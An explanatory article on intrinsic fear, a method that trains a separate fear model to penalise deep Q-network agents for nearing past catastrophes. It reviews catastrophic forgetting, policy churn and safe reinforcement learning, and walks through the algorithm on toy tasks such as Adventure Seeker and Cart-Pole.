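# Intrinsic fear: penalising deep reinforcement learning agents for nearing catastrophe

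## Background: reward, catastrophe and forgetting

Intrinsic fear is a method for training software agents by reward while discouraging them from repeating past catastrophes. Zachary Lipton and colleagues proposed it in November 2016. It gives the agent a second neural network, the fear model, which learns from past catastrophes to estimate how likely it is that another is close. The training procedure multiplies that estimate by a constant and subtracts the result from the reward. The designer has to supply a way to recognise a catastrophe once it has happened, but doesn't have to describe what leads up to one, because the fear model learns that.

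### Learning from reward

Intrinsic fear is a reinforcement learning method. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes reinforcement learning as a class of methods for sequential decisions, in which an agent acts, its environment responds, and the agent looks for the way of acting that brings the largest expected sum of rewards.

Suppose a walker is on a hill path with eleven positions, numbered from 0 at the foot to 10 at the top, with a cliff beyond position 10. At each time step the walker moves one position uphill or downhill and receives a reward equal to a tenth of its new position's number (0.8 for arriving at position 8, for example). A step uphill from position 10 takes it over the cliff, which earns 0 and ends the episode.

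The walker's position is its *state*, $s$, and its *actions*, $a$, are to go uphill or downhill. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state. "Always go uphill" is a bad policy because it collects 5.5 points on the way up and nothing after that. The best policy climbs to the top and then moves back and forth between positions 9 and 10 until the episode ends.

The agent compares rewards now with rewards later using a *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 ten steps away counts as about 0.35 now. The *Q-value* $Q(s,a)$ is the discounted sum of rewards the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as possible from there on. At the top of this hill, $Q(10, \text{downhill})$ is about 9.47 and $Q(10, \text{uphill})$ is 0. An agent with the right Q-values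 can behave well just by taking the action with the larger Q-value in each state.

Q-learning estimates these numbers from experience. After each step the agent has a record of four things: the state, the action, the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$. It moves its estimate of $Q(s,a)$ towards the target

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

where $a'$ runs over the actions available in the next state. If the episode has ended, the target is just $r$. For the step from position 9 up to position 10 the target is $1.0 + 0.9 \times 9.47$, or about 9.53. For the step over the cliff it is 0. The first of these targets contains one of the agent's own estimates, so a wrong value at position 10 soon becomes a wrong value at position 9 as well.

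A table can hold every Q-value for a hill with eleven positions, but not for a video game, which has far too many possible screens. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) replaced the table with a neural network, the deep Q-network or DQN, which takes the last four frames of the game as input and outputs one Q-value per action. The network trains on random samples from a *replay buffer*, which stores recent transitions. Training also uses *random exploration*, in which the agent ignores its Q-values with a small probability $\epsilon$ and picks an action at random, so that it keeps trying actions whose current Q-values are lower.

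In those Atari runs, training lasted ten million frames, the buffer held the most recent million, and $\epsilon$ fell from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames and stayed there. A walker exploring at that final rate will step over the cliff one time in twenty when it stands on position 10, however good its Q-values are. Exploration therefore makes some falls unavoidable. Intrinsic fear is meant to prevent the falls that happen because the Q-values favour stepping over an edge the agent had learned to avoid.

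### Why a table remembers and a network can forget

The walker's table has 22 entries, one for each combination of position and action. Once the entry for "uphill from position 10" has dropped to 0, it stays at 0 until the walker tries that step again, even if the walker spends the next million steps at the foot of the hill.

A network has no separate entries. All its outputs depend on the same weights, so training on one input also moves the output for others. Lan, Vasan and Mahmood (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Forgetting with Elephant Activation Functions*, write this out for a single step of gradient descent. If $f_w$ is the network and the update uses the input $x_t$, the output at some other input $x$ changes by approximately

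$$-\alpha \, \nabla_f L(x_t) \, \langle \nabla_w f_w(x), \nabla_w f_w(x_t) \rangle$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\nabla_f L(x_t)$ is the slope of the error at the input being trained on. The last factor is large when the two outputs depend on the same weights in the same way, and zero when they share no weights. It is zero for two different entries of a table, but usually not for a network. Making it zero everywhere would be undesirable, because this spillover also lets a network give sensible values for screens it has never seen. Lan and colleagues note that a table can avoid forgetting only by giving up that ability to generalise.

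On the hill, the spillover does harm at the edge, position 10. Moving uphill is the right choice from every position up to 9, where its value is about 9.53, but at position 10 its value is 0. A smooth function trained mostly on the lower slopes will assign it a high value at position 10 too, unless training keeps including examples of falls. Suppose that after several falls the low value has spilled over to the neighbouring positions, and the walker has settled halfway down the hill. Its new experience contains no falls. The replay buffer delays the consequences, but as Mnih and colleagues point out, their buffer does not distinguish important transitions from unimportant ones and always overwrites old ones with recent ones. Eventually the last fall is overwritten. The network goes on training on slopes where moving uphill is right, its value estimate for moving uphill at the edge rises again,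 and the next time the walker climbs that far it may well step off.

The next section gives evidence that real DQNs behave this way. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) cleanly demonstrated the difference between shared and separate representations in *Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning*. They built two unconnected rooms, each a 20-by-20 grid. The agent should head for the bottom-right corner in one room and the top-left corner in the other. The input includes the room number, so the agent always has enough information to tell them apart. A third of the way through training, they moved the agent from the first room to the second. The DQN's performance in the first room collapsed completely. A simpler learner, whose representation gave each room its own features, continued to do well in the first room while it learned the second.

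In that experiment the researchers moved the agent, whereas the walker moves itself by changing its policy. As the policy keeps changing, so do the data, which Liu and colleagues list as one of the usual explanations for why reinforcement learning is so prone to forgetting. The other two are that consecutive observations resemble each other and that the targets shift as the network's own estimates shift. They call these explanations conventional wisdom because they are hard to check outside small examples.

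Newer algorithms have not eliminated forgetting. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports it in all three types of agent it compares, and finds that the replay buffer helps only if it retains enough samples from earlier tasks. *Don't Forget the Critic* (2026) finds that conventional methods for value-based agents, such as the DQN, either adapt poorly or forget when the same tasks recur in cycles. Both papers study switches between distinct tasks, so they are only indirect evidence about forgetting a rare disaster within a single task. However, Lan and colleagues argue that forgetting can also occur within a single task, because the agent's data and targets shift during training.

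### Catastrophe states and danger states

A *catastrophe state* is a state that the designer knows in advance a good policy should rarely or never enter, and can recognise once it has happened. A *catastrophe detector* is a function that returns 1 for a catastrophe state and 0 for any other. For the walker, it only has to check whether the walker is still on the path. In a video game, it could check whether the player has just lost a life. Such a detector is usually easy to write because it doesn't have to give any warning before a catastrophe.

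A *danger state* is a state from which the agent can reach a catastrophe state within a small number of steps. Danger states and catastrophe states together make up the *danger zone*. If that number is two, the walker's danger zone consists of positions 9 and 10, plus the fall.

Distance here means the number of steps in the shortest sequence of transitions that leads to the catastrophe, which can differ greatly from distance in space. If a sheet of ice on the hill, twenty metres from the edge, carries anyone who walks onto it over the cliff in a single step, the spot just before the ice is two steps from catastrophe. A ledge half a metre from the drop, but behind a fence that takes thirty steps to walk around, is more than thirty steps away. Counting steps is also practical because it requires no map. The agent has a record of what it did, so it can count backwards after a fall.

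Intrinsic fear assumes that a good policy rarely or never enters this zone. If so, a penalty inside the zone barely lowers a good policy's total reward. Whether the assumption holds depends on the task. It's false for the walker as described so far, because the best policy spends all its time on positions 9 and 10, one or two steps from death. A penalty on those positions could only leave the best policy unchanged or replace it with a worse one.

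If wind now reverses one step in ten, standing at the top is no longer a good idea. The best policy (with the same $\gamma$ of 0.9) is to move back and forth between positions 8 and 9, which puts the agent on position 10 in only about one step in twenty. If the danger zone contains position 10 and the fall, the assumption now roughly holds. If the zone also includes position 9, the assumption fails again, because the agent spends nearly half its time there. Whether the assumption holds on this hill therefore depends on the wind and on how wide the designer makes the zone.

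A second condition, easier to overlook, is that some states must be closer to catastrophe than others. A car can't hit a pedestrian within the next second if no pedestrian is nearby, so it makes sense to describe only some traffic scenes as near a collision. If any action in any state could cause immediate disaster, every state would be in the danger zone, and penalising them all would not help the agent decide where to go.

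### Penalties and bonuses

*Reward shaping* means adding a term to a task's reward to guide learning. If the agent computes that term itself, rather than receiving it from the environment, the term is called an *intrinsic reward*. Intrinsic fear is a form of reward shaping in which the intrinsic reward is negative.

The better-known intrinsic reward is a curiosity bonus, which rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar states. The bonus is meant to shrink as the agent gets to know a state, because that state then needs less exploration. A fear penalty depends on nearness to catastrophe and has to persist after a state becomes familiar, since the problem begins when the agent has been away from danger for a long time. The two can also conflict. A cliff edge is unfamiliar to a walker that has stayed on low ground for a million steps, so a curiosity bonus would be highest where a fear penalty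 should also be highest.

Attaching a large negative reward to the fall would often be enough for an agent with a table. A DQN, however, stores the consequences of that reward in the same shared weights as everything else, and it relearns them only from examples of falls, which its buffer discards. The way rewards are scaled in training can also be an obstacle. Mnih and colleagues set every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1 during training so that one learning rate would suit all the games, and they acknowledge that an agent trained this way cannot tell a large loss from a small one. The fear penalty avoids the first problem because it comes from a separate model with its own store of examples. It also applies before the fall, while the walker can still turn back.

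### Earlier ideas about safe learning

Researchers worried about agents damaging themselves or their surroundings well before the DQN. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández (2015) sort this work into two families. Methods in the first change what the agent optimises, for example by making it maximise its worst-case return or by constraining the policies it may adopt. Methods in the second change only how the agent explores, using a teacher, demonstrations or a measure of risk to keep it away from dangerous states while it learns.

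Intrinsic fear belongs mainly to the first family, and it has a close relative there. Some methods maximise the expected return minus a weighted measure of risk:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi(R) - \beta \omega$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $R$ the return (the discounted sum of rewards), $\omega$ the risk and $\beta$ the weight on it. Peter Geibel and Fritz Wysotzki, in 2005, took $\omega$ to be the probability that the policy ends up in an error state. That is already most of the idea of a fear penalty. What differs is mainly the form of the estimate. Geibel and Wysotzki's risk concerns everything the current policy will go on to do, while a fear model answers a narrower question about the next few steps, and the training procedure subtracts the answer at every step.

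The survey's criticisms of this group of methods largely apply to intrinsic fear too. García and Fernández warn that an agent whose action values include a conservative correction may become too pessimistic, and that the distortion hides the true long-term value of its actions. They also observe that Geibel and Wysotzki's agent has to visit error states repeatedly before it can estimate the risk. An agent whose fear model starts from nothing has to do the same. This is a serious restriction, because a method that learns from catastrophes can't prevent the first one. It is much better suited to a simulator, where falls do no physical damage, than to a real machine, where even one fall is unacceptable.

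In *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008) sought to avoid disasters entirely, because they had industrial plants in mind. They call a transition fatal if its reward falls below a set threshold. A state is supercritical if no policy starting from it can guarantee that a fatal transition will never occur, and critical if it is not supercritical but at least one available action is fatal or leads to a supercritical state. Their agent has two safeguards, a safety function and a backup policy. Before the agent acts, the safety function estimates the lowest reward that would follow if it took the action and then handed control to the backup policy. The backup policy, which may be the controller already running the plant, is meant to return the system to familiar and safe states.

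One study tested safe exploration on a simplified simulation of a gas turbine, where more fuel produces more power but also causes humming in the combustion chamber that can damage the machine. Exploring safely is difficult because many states have acceptable current rewards but lead inevitably to a fatal transition. In both experiments, the agent explored a large part of the state space without a fatal transition. A standard learning method then used the data from each run to recover a policy with the same average reward as the optimal one, 1.166.

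That is a much stronger result than intrinsic fear aims for, but it has stronger preconditions. The agent must start in a safe state, safe policies must exist, and somebody has to provide a backup policy or the data to learn one. The walker example shows how restrictive these conditions are. Suppose the fall's reward lies below the threshold. In still air, only position 10 is critical, and a backup policy of "go downhill" keeps the walker from falling. In wind, a long enough run of gusts can carry the walker over the edge from anywhere on the hill, so no policy can guarantee that it won't fall, and every position is supercritical, even the foot of the hill. The number of steps to the edge still distinguishes the foot of the hill from positions near the edge.

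## Checking whether an agent repeats old disasters, and why

The case for a fear model depends on a claim about how deep Q-networks fail. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) argue that these networks go through the same cycle as the walker, in which a safe policy stops producing falls, the replay buffer discards the old ones, and the policy drifts back to the edge.

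A bigger buffer slows the cycle. But Lipton and colleagues argue that even an agent that keeps all its experience, and samples from it uniformly, will end up training on almost no catastrophes. Suppose an agent falls 100 times early on and then behaves safely until it has taken ten million steps. One stored transition in 100,000 is a fall, so a training batch of 32 contains a fall about once in every 3,000 updates. It takes experiments to show whether that is too rare to keep the agent from relapsing.

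### Two tasks that a DQN ought to solve

Lipton and colleagues designed a toy task, Adventure Seeker, to provoke the failure. It is the walker's hill with a continuous position. The state is a single number $s$ between 0 and 1, and each episode starts at a random position between 0.25 and 0.75. The agent goes left, downhill ($a = -1$), or right, uphill ($a = +1$), and its position changes according to

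$$s_{t+1} = s_t + 0.01\,a_t + \eta, \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\ 0.01^2)$$

so the random noise $\eta$ is typically as large as the step itself. The reward at each step equals the position. If the position goes above 1 or below 0, the player falls off the hill and the episode ends. A fall carries no penalty of its own, and the player just loses whatever it would have gone on to earn.

The task is easy because a good policy only has to go right below some threshold and left above it. With the threshold at 0.9 and no random exploration, the player earns about 0.9 per step and, by a rough calculation, falls less than once in a hundred million steps. A player that always goes right from the middle of the hill lasts about 50 steps and collects about 37 points. So if a trained agent keeps falling, noise alone doesn't explain it.

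The DQN, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units, quickly found a good policy and stopped falling. With more training, its policy collapsed to moving right from every position, and it kept dying periodically. Lipton and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the reward, which keeps rising all the way to the edge.

Their other toy task, Cart-Pole, is a standard test in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. At each step the agent observes the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity, then pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force. It earns 1 for every step on which the pole stays up and the cart stays on the screen. It fails if the pole falls to either side or the cart runs off either side of the screen. A perfect policy never drops the pole, but the DQN settled at a rate of catastrophes per step that further training did not lower.

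A constant failure rate doesn't prove forgetting, because random exploration can also produce one. On Adventure Seeker the policy is easy to inspect, and random exploration can't produce a policy that favours going right everywhere. On Cart-Pole the failure rate alone doesn't rule out exploration as the cause.

Someone checking their own agent can avoid this ambiguity by pausing training at regular intervals, switching off exploration, and counting catastrophes over a fixed number of steps. If the cumulative count flattens, the agent has learned to avoid the disaster and still does. Long flat stretches broken by sudden rises suggest that it repeatedly learns to avoid the disaster and then forgets. A steady rise suggests either that it never learned, or that something disturbs the policy far more often than a slow cycle of forgetting would.

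### Whether off-policy learning is to blame

Q-learning is an *off-policy* method. Its target contains the largest Q-value in the next state, as if the agent would always act greedily from then on, while the agent actually takes some random actions and trains partly on data from older policies. Off-policy learning with a neural network can be unstable for reasons unrelated to forgetting. One way to check for this is to train the same agent with expected SARSA, which replaces the maximum with an average over the actions that the agent's current policy $\pi$ would take:

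$$y = r + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, Q(s', a')$$

On the hill, this target accounts for the chance of a random step over the edge, so it should already favour keeping some distance from it. If agents trained this way stopped falling, the maximum in the Q-learning target would probably have been the cause of the falls.

Off-policy learning may make relapses worse, but they can also happen without it. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) trained A3C, which adjusts its policy directly using its own latest actions and keeps no replay buffer. On the game Pong, it also kept returning to actions that had brought it large penalties.

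### Interference within a single game

Forgetting requires that training on one part of a task damages what the network has learned about another. Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues (2020), in *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games*, looked for this inside individual Atari games, which researchers had usually treated as single tasks. They trained an agent until its score stopped improving, copied its network, then started the copy at the point where the original had reached its highest score and trained it only on what came after. Because the two networks had separate weights, learning the later part of the game could no longer harm play in the earlier part.

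In Montezuma's Revenge, a game of many rooms, the original agent got stuck at about 6,600 points, and the copy raised the maximum to 14,500. Across the suite of games, the copy improved the score by a median of 25% for Rainbow, an extended DQN, and 17% for the plain DQN. Neither extra training nor a larger network explains the gain. Training the original Rainbow agent for twice as long brought a median gain of only 3.3%, and doubling the size of the network brought a gain of at most 7.4%.

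Fedus and colleagues also measured the interference directly. They divided each game into segments by score, trained the network on one segment, and recorded how its prediction errors changed in the others. In Montezuma's Revenge, training on any of the first five segments raised the errors in all the rest. In Pong, training on one segment usually lowered the errors elsewhere. Interference within a task is real and common, but it varies widely between games. Because they studied stalled progress rather than repeated disasters, they established the mechanism that the claimed cycle needs but did not show that it brings agents back to old catastrophes.

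A more recent paper, *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026), follows PPO, another method that adjusts its policy directly, as it learns to cross a grid of four rooms. Around iteration 50, the network that estimates values rated positions along the left wall too highly, and the agent's true performance there fell sharply. The same run shows catastrophic forgetting at iteration 90 and another overestimate, in a different corner, at iteration 100. Overestimation and forgetting both look like a sudden relapse to someone who sees only the agent's behaviour.

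### Policies that change without forgetting

A policy can also change for reasons unrelated to missing data. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured how often a single update changes the greedy action, the one with the highest Q-value. On Atari games, one update changed it in about 9% of states for one DQN variant and about 6% for a very different agent. Even late in training on Pong, when performance had stopped changing, the figure was around 5%. When they asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the greedy action in 10% of states, the median guess was 1,000.

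In further experiments relevant to forgetting, Schaul and colleagues trained an agent normally for 50 million frames and then fixed the distribution of its training data, so that its changing policy could no longer affect what it learned from. The churn continued, as it did when they replaced the moving targets with the returns the agent had actually received. It dropped sharply only when they froze every layer except the last, making the network a linear function of fixed features. They conclude that the most likely cause is noisy updates to a network in which every update can affect every state.

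Churn is mostly harmless because the greedy action usually changes where two actions have nearly the same value. A method that widens the gap between the best action and the next best reduces churn. On Adventure Seeker, the gap is small over most of the hill, where one step left or right makes little difference, and large at the edge. Churn alone should therefore produce scattered wrong moves lower on the hill and few at the edge, where they are fatal. This makes it a poor explanation for a DQN that goes right from every position, but a better one for failures on Cart-Pole, where several wrong pushes in a row can drop the pole. *Moments Matter* (2026) describes a related problem, in which slight changes to a policy's parameters cause large changes in behaviour and sudden drops in return.

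Wissmann, Hein and colleagues (2025) present the most direct challenge to the forgetting explanation on Cart-Pole in *Is Q-learning an Ill-posed Problem?*. They trained on a fixed set of 20,000 transitions collected with a random policy. A random policy soon drops the pole, so the data contained plenty of failures, and these stayed in the set throughout training. They then removed other suspected causes of instability one at a time. Ordinary Q-learning computes its targets from its own estimates, so they replaced those estimates with simulated runs of the current policy, first in a learned model of the task and then with the task's exact equations. Each change made learning more stable, but even with essentially correct targets, only 28% of 100 iterations produced a policy that kept the pole up. In one run, the policy succeeded from all 1,000 starting states at iteration 18 and failed completely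 at iteration 19.

When the researchers retrained the network on identical targets from different random starting weights, the resulting policies varied widely in quality, and the training error did not predict which would be good. They suggest this happens because the true Q-values jump. Two almost identical pole angles can lead to very different futures under the same policy, but a network smooths over these jumps. If this makes the network overrate the wrong action for several steps in a row, the pole falls.

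This is strong evidence that a Cart-Pole agent can relapse even when its training data still includes every past failure, but it isn't evidence that Lipton and colleagues' agents relapsed for the same reason. Wissmann and colleagues fit a network to a full set of new targets at each iteration, while a DQN makes many small updates to one network, so its policy may change less abruptly between versions. Wissmann and colleagues also used a different reward, which falls as the cart or the pole moves away from the centre.

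### Oscillation between policies

Policy oscillation is an older explanation. *Policy iteration*, the textbook procedure behind Q-learning, alternates between estimating the values of the current policy and switching to the actions with the highest estimates. *Reliable Policy Iteration* (2025) explains that with exact values, every new policy is provably better than the last. When a network only approximates the values, that guarantee no longer holds, and the procedure can cycle through the same policies.

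On the hill, for example, suppose the network is so crude that it must rank the same action highest everywhere, and the agent barely discounts future rewards. A policy of always going left runs off the bottom, so going right has the higher value under that policy. A policy of always going right runs off the top, so going left then has the higher value. The agent switches back and forth for ever without forgetting anything, because each switch is the correct response to the values of the policy it has just tried.

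Schaul and colleagues doubt that oscillation explains the churn they measured, because their networks should have been large enough to approximate any relevant value function reasonably well, and because wider and deeper networks churned more. The argument seems reasonable for Adventure Seeker too, where a network with 128 hidden units has to process only a single number. It is weaker for Cart-Pole if the true values there jump as Wissmann and colleagues found, because even a large network misrepresents the values if it smooths over the jumps. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists chattering around a good policy as a known behaviour of value-based methods, along with collapse, which researchers have also seen in policy-based methods.

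### Measurements that would separate the causes

The most informative experiment would permanently reserve a fixed share of every training batch for transitions from past falls and the steps leading up to them. Relapses should then become rare if forgetting causes them, but continue if the cause is oscillation or churn. Enlarging the replay buffer is a weaker version of the same test. If forgetting is the cause, a buffer ten times as large should make the safe periods much longer. But a larger buffer also makes the training data change more slowly, which could steady an oscillating agent too.

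Another useful check is to record the Q-values of a fixed set of states near the edge after every update, along with the number of falls still in the buffer. Forgetting should appear as a slow rise in the value of stepping off, starting when falls become scarce in the buffer. Churn should appear as rapid flips between actions, even when the buffer is full of falls. Oscillation should appear as a repeating cycle through the same few policies, with each change in the values following a change of policy.

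The effect of network size can also help identify the cause. A larger network should reduce classic oscillation, which occurs when a network can't represent the values it needs. But churn increased with network size in Schaul and colleagues' experiments, and Fedus and colleagues found that doubling the network reduced interference far less than using two separate networks.

Lipton and colleagues' evidence includes none of these measurements. Forgetting is still the best explanation for Adventure Seeker, where the agent first learns a good policy and then drifts away from it in the direction that safe data would push it. Schaul and colleagues mention an earlier experiment that supports this explanation, in which Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney took a copy of a well-trained agent and continued to train it only on data from its original, successful policy. Even with that data, the copy could become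 unstable and sometimes collapse. The cause is much less certain on Cart-Pole.

### A larger negative reward

The obvious remedy is to penalise the agent more heavily for disasters. Saunders and colleagues tested this as the baseline for a different method. In that method, a person watches the agent and blocks catastrophic actions for the first four and a half hours, and then a classifier trained on the person's decisions takes over. The baseline agents also had human protection at first, but afterwards nothing blocked their catastrophic actions, and they only received a negative reward for each catastrophe.

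The researchers chose a catastrophe for each of three Atari games. These were moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the agent's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and dying on the first level in Road Runner. The agent can easily avoid each of these at the last moment. The penalty exceeded the largest total return of an episode by 46 points in Pong and 15,000 points in Road Runner, so no later gain could make up for a catastrophe. Such a large penalty was impossible in Space Invaders because the agent was a DQN variant with every reward clipped to 1 or −1.

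The penalised agents caused far fewer catastrophes than an agent without oversight, which caused more than ten thousand in each game. But their catastrophe rate did not appear to be falling to zero in any of the three games. To find out why, Saunders and colleagues examined an A3C agent that had learned Pong with the blocking in place, and counted how often it still attempted a catastrophic action. They compared its normal behaviour, in which it samples actions from its policy, with a deterministic version that always takes the most probable action. They also compared continued learning with a learning rate of zero.

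| How the agent chooses actions | Learning rate | Attempted catastrophes per episode (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Samples from its policy | 0.0001 | 0.012 (0.004) |
| Takes the most probable action | 0.0001 | 0.079 (0.017) |
| Samples from its policy | 0 | 0.003 (0.001) |
| Takes the most probable action | 0 | 0 (0) |

The agent became safer when its learning was stopped, but not when only the randomness in its actions was removed. With learning switched off, the agent that always took its most probable action never attempted a catastrophic one. It had reached a safe policy, but further training kept making that policy unsafe. Even after the agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and 0.3.

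This is strong evidence that continued learning causes the relapses, and it rules out random action choice as the main cause. Saunders and colleagues also take it as strong evidence of catastrophic forgetting, but a learning rate of zero stops churn and oscillation too, so the experiment doesn't show which of the three caused the relapses. Another reason for caution is that Fedus and colleagues found that training on one part of Pong generally helps in the others. The two results can both be right, because Fedus and colleagues tested a different agent, which had a replay buffer, and divided the game by score rather than by the paddle's distance from the bottom of the screen.

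The decision whether to use a fear penalty doesn't depend on which cause is right, because a very large penalty at the disaster itself reduced catastrophes but did not end them.

### Replaying disasters and keeping old experience

If agents relapse because catastrophes have become rare in the training data, sampling catastrophes more often should help. Lipton and colleagues tried this on their toy tasks and found no improvement over the ordinary DQN. They conclude that the agent needs the notion of a danger zone. They give no numbers and don't say whether old catastrophes stayed in memory permanently. If the catastrophes did stay, this test was close to the most informative experiment described above, and its result counts against the simplest version of the forgetting explanation.

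The two can be reconciled because a Q-learning agent works backwards from a fall. The last transition before the fall lowers the value of the last action, which then lowers the value of the action before it, and so on. Replaying only the catastrophe updates only the last action's value. The earlier transitions, where the agent could still have turned back, grow rare in the buffer just as the falls do. This is especially serious on Cart-Pole, because both actions are useless by the time the pole is about to fall, so more practice on that moment doesn't teach the agent which way to push. A replay method would have to store the whole sequence of transitions leading to the disaster. The fear model's buffers store the last few steps before each catastrophe.

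Prioritised replay, a common technique that favours transitions with large prediction errors, isn't a reliable substitute. It replays a catastrophic transition only if it is still in the buffer and the network's prediction for it is already wrong. Fedus and colleagues found that prioritised replay can even worsen interference. In Montezuma's Revenge, their agent trained almost entirely on the first stage of the game, then on all the stages it had found, then mainly on the last. After longer training, it switched back and forth between them.

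Keeping a broad sample of old experience works much better when the agent has to remember whole tasks. Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues (2019), in *Experience Replay for Continual Learning*, propose CLEAR, which trains on equal parts new and stored experience. On the stored half, it also penalises the network for moving away from the action probabilities and value estimates it had when the experience was new. They tested it on three tasks in a simulated 3D environment, cycling the agent through them repeatedly.

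Rolnick and colleagues tested whether tasks are hard to learn together because they make conflicting demands on one network or because later training overwrites what came earlier. They trained a separate agent on each task, one agent on all three tasks at once, and one on the tasks in turn. On the first task, the average scores over training were 29.2 for separate training, 32.4 for simultaneous training and 18.0 for training in turn. The tasks were therefore compatible, and the loss came from overwriting. With CLEAR, the agent that took the tasks in turn scored 31.4, and it still scored 28.7 without CLEAR's penalty for drifting from past behaviour.

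In a run of 900 million frames, the method worked nearly as well with a buffer of 5 million as with one of 450 million, as long as the buffer held a uniform random sample of everything the agent had experienced.

A rare disaster is a harder case than a task that fills a third of the agent's experience. If an agent falls 100 times in 900 million frames, a uniform sample of 5 million frames will contain about half a fall on average. Exempting disasters from random deletion would fix this, but it requires the same catastrophe detector that intrinsic fear does.

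CLEAR penalises an agent for drifting from its past behaviour. In the frames before a fall, that behaviour is often what caused the fall, so copying it would preserve the mistake. Rolnick and colleagues expect this to matter less as examples of better behaviour fill the buffer. But few such examples come from the edge of a cliff, because an agent that has learned to avoid the edge no longer goes there.

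## Training the fear model and subtracting the penalty

Intrinsic fear stores the steps leading up to each fall separately from the replay buffer and trains the fear model to recognise them.

The fear model $F$ takes a state and outputs a score between 0 and 1. A score near 1 means the state resembles those that came just before past catastrophes. In the first experiments, the fear model had the same architecture as the DQN but separate weights. Lipton and colleagues note that any classifier could work, even one that shares part of the DQN's network. Sharing would save computation, but every update to the DQN could then change the fear scores, much as training on the lower slopes changes the DQN's values at the edge.

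The designer also chooses two main constants. The *danger radius* $k_r$ is the number of steps before a catastrophe that count as dangerous, and the *penalty weight* $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty for a fear score of 1. Lipton and colleagues call these the fear radius and the fear factor, respectively.

### One step of training

At each time step, the algorithm does the following:

1. The agent takes a random action with probability $\epsilon$, and otherwise takes the action with the highest Q-value. The fear model plays no part in this choice.
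2. The agent observes the reward and the next state, then adds the transition $(s, a, r, s')$ to the replay buffer.
3. If the next state is a catastrophe, the algorithm looks back over the episode. It adds the last $k_r$ states before the catastrophe to the *danger buffer* and all earlier states to the *safe buffer*. If the episode lasted fewer than $k_r$ steps, all its states go into the danger buffer.
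4. The DQN trains on a random batch from the replay buffer, using a target that includes the fear penalty.
5. The fear model trains on a batch that contains equal numbers of states from the danger buffer, with label 1, and from the safe buffer, with label 0.

Suppose a player on Adventure Seeker, the continuous version of the walker's hill, falls on its 60th step. With a danger radius of 5, the five states before the fall go into the danger buffer and the other 55 into the safe buffer. The fear model learns from these labels that positions near 1 are dangerous, so nobody has to specify this.

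The fear model's training error is the log loss, a standard measure for classifiers. For a state with label $\ell$, it is

$$-\ell \log F(s) - (1 - \ell) \log\bigl(1 - F(s)\bigr)$$

A score of 0.8 gives a loss of about 0.22 if the state came from the danger buffer and about 1.61 if it came from the safe buffer. If the same kind of state appears in both buffers, a score between 0 and 1 minimises the fear model's average loss.

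The DQN's new target is

$$y = \begin{cases} r - \lambda & \text{if } s' \text{ ends the episode} \\ r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - \lambda F(s') & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The first line sets the catastrophe state's fear score to exactly 1, so the fear model never has to score it. The catastrophe state doesn't go into the danger buffer either. Early in training, a smaller weight $\lambda_t$ replaces $\lambda$. It rises linearly from 0 to $\lambda$ over $k_\lambda$ steps, which gives the fear model time to learn before its scores count in full.

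### A worked update

Suppose the player on Adventure Seeker steps right and arrives at position 0.96, which earns a reward of 0.96. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99. The largest Q-value at the new position is 90, which is roughly what a player earns by staying around position 0.9 for ever, since $0.9 / (1 - 0.99) = 90$. The ordinary target is

$$0.96 + 0.99 \times 90 = 90.06$$

The edge is only four ordinary steps away, so suppose the fear model gives the new position a score of 0.8. With $\lambda = 40$, the value Lipton and colleagues used on this task, the penalty is 32 and the target becomes

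$$90.06 - 40 \times 0.8 = 58.06$$

How this reduction compares with the reduction for the other action matters more than its size. Stepping left from the same starting point would have taken the player to 0.94. Suppose the largest Q-value there is also 90 and the fear score is 0.5. Without the penalty, the target for going left is 90.04, which is 0.02 lower than the target for going right. With the penalty, the target for going left is 70.04, which is almost 12 higher than the target for going right. A single noisy update can easily reverse a difference of 0.02 in the network's estimates, but a difference of 12 is much harder to reverse. The penalty could therefore also help if the underlying problem is churn.

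The penalised target is the ordinary Q-learning target with the reward $r$ replaced by $r - \lambda F(s')$. The Q-values therefore include the fear penalties that the agent expects to incur later, so they no longer predict the game score. If the player could stay for ever at positions with a fear score of 0.8, the penalties would lower its Q-values there by $32 / (1 - 0.99) = 3{,}200$. Comparisons between agents with and without a fear model therefore need to use the rewards the agents actually collect.

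The algorithm computes $F(s')$ each time a transition comes up in a batch, rather than storing the penalty with the transition. Suppose the player passed through position 0.96 before the fear model had learned anything. Once the fear model has learned that this position is dangerous, that old transition gets the full penalty the next time the DQN trains on it, even if the player hasn't returned there.

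### What the fear model keeps and the DQN can still lose

The printed algorithm sets no maximum length for the danger buffer and never removes states from it. A long safe period doesn't remove old falls from the fear model's training data or make them rarer in it. In the previous section's example of 100 falls in ten million steps, a DQN batch contained a fall about once every 3,000 updates. With a danger radius of 5, the same agent's danger buffer holds about 500 states, and every fear batch of 32 contains 16 of them. Each danger state therefore comes up about once every 31 updates, however long ago the fall was.

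An implementation with limited memory could cap the danger buffer and replace its oldest entries with new ones. This does less harm than capping the replay buffer, because only new falls add entries to the danger buffer, so safe steps never displace old ones.

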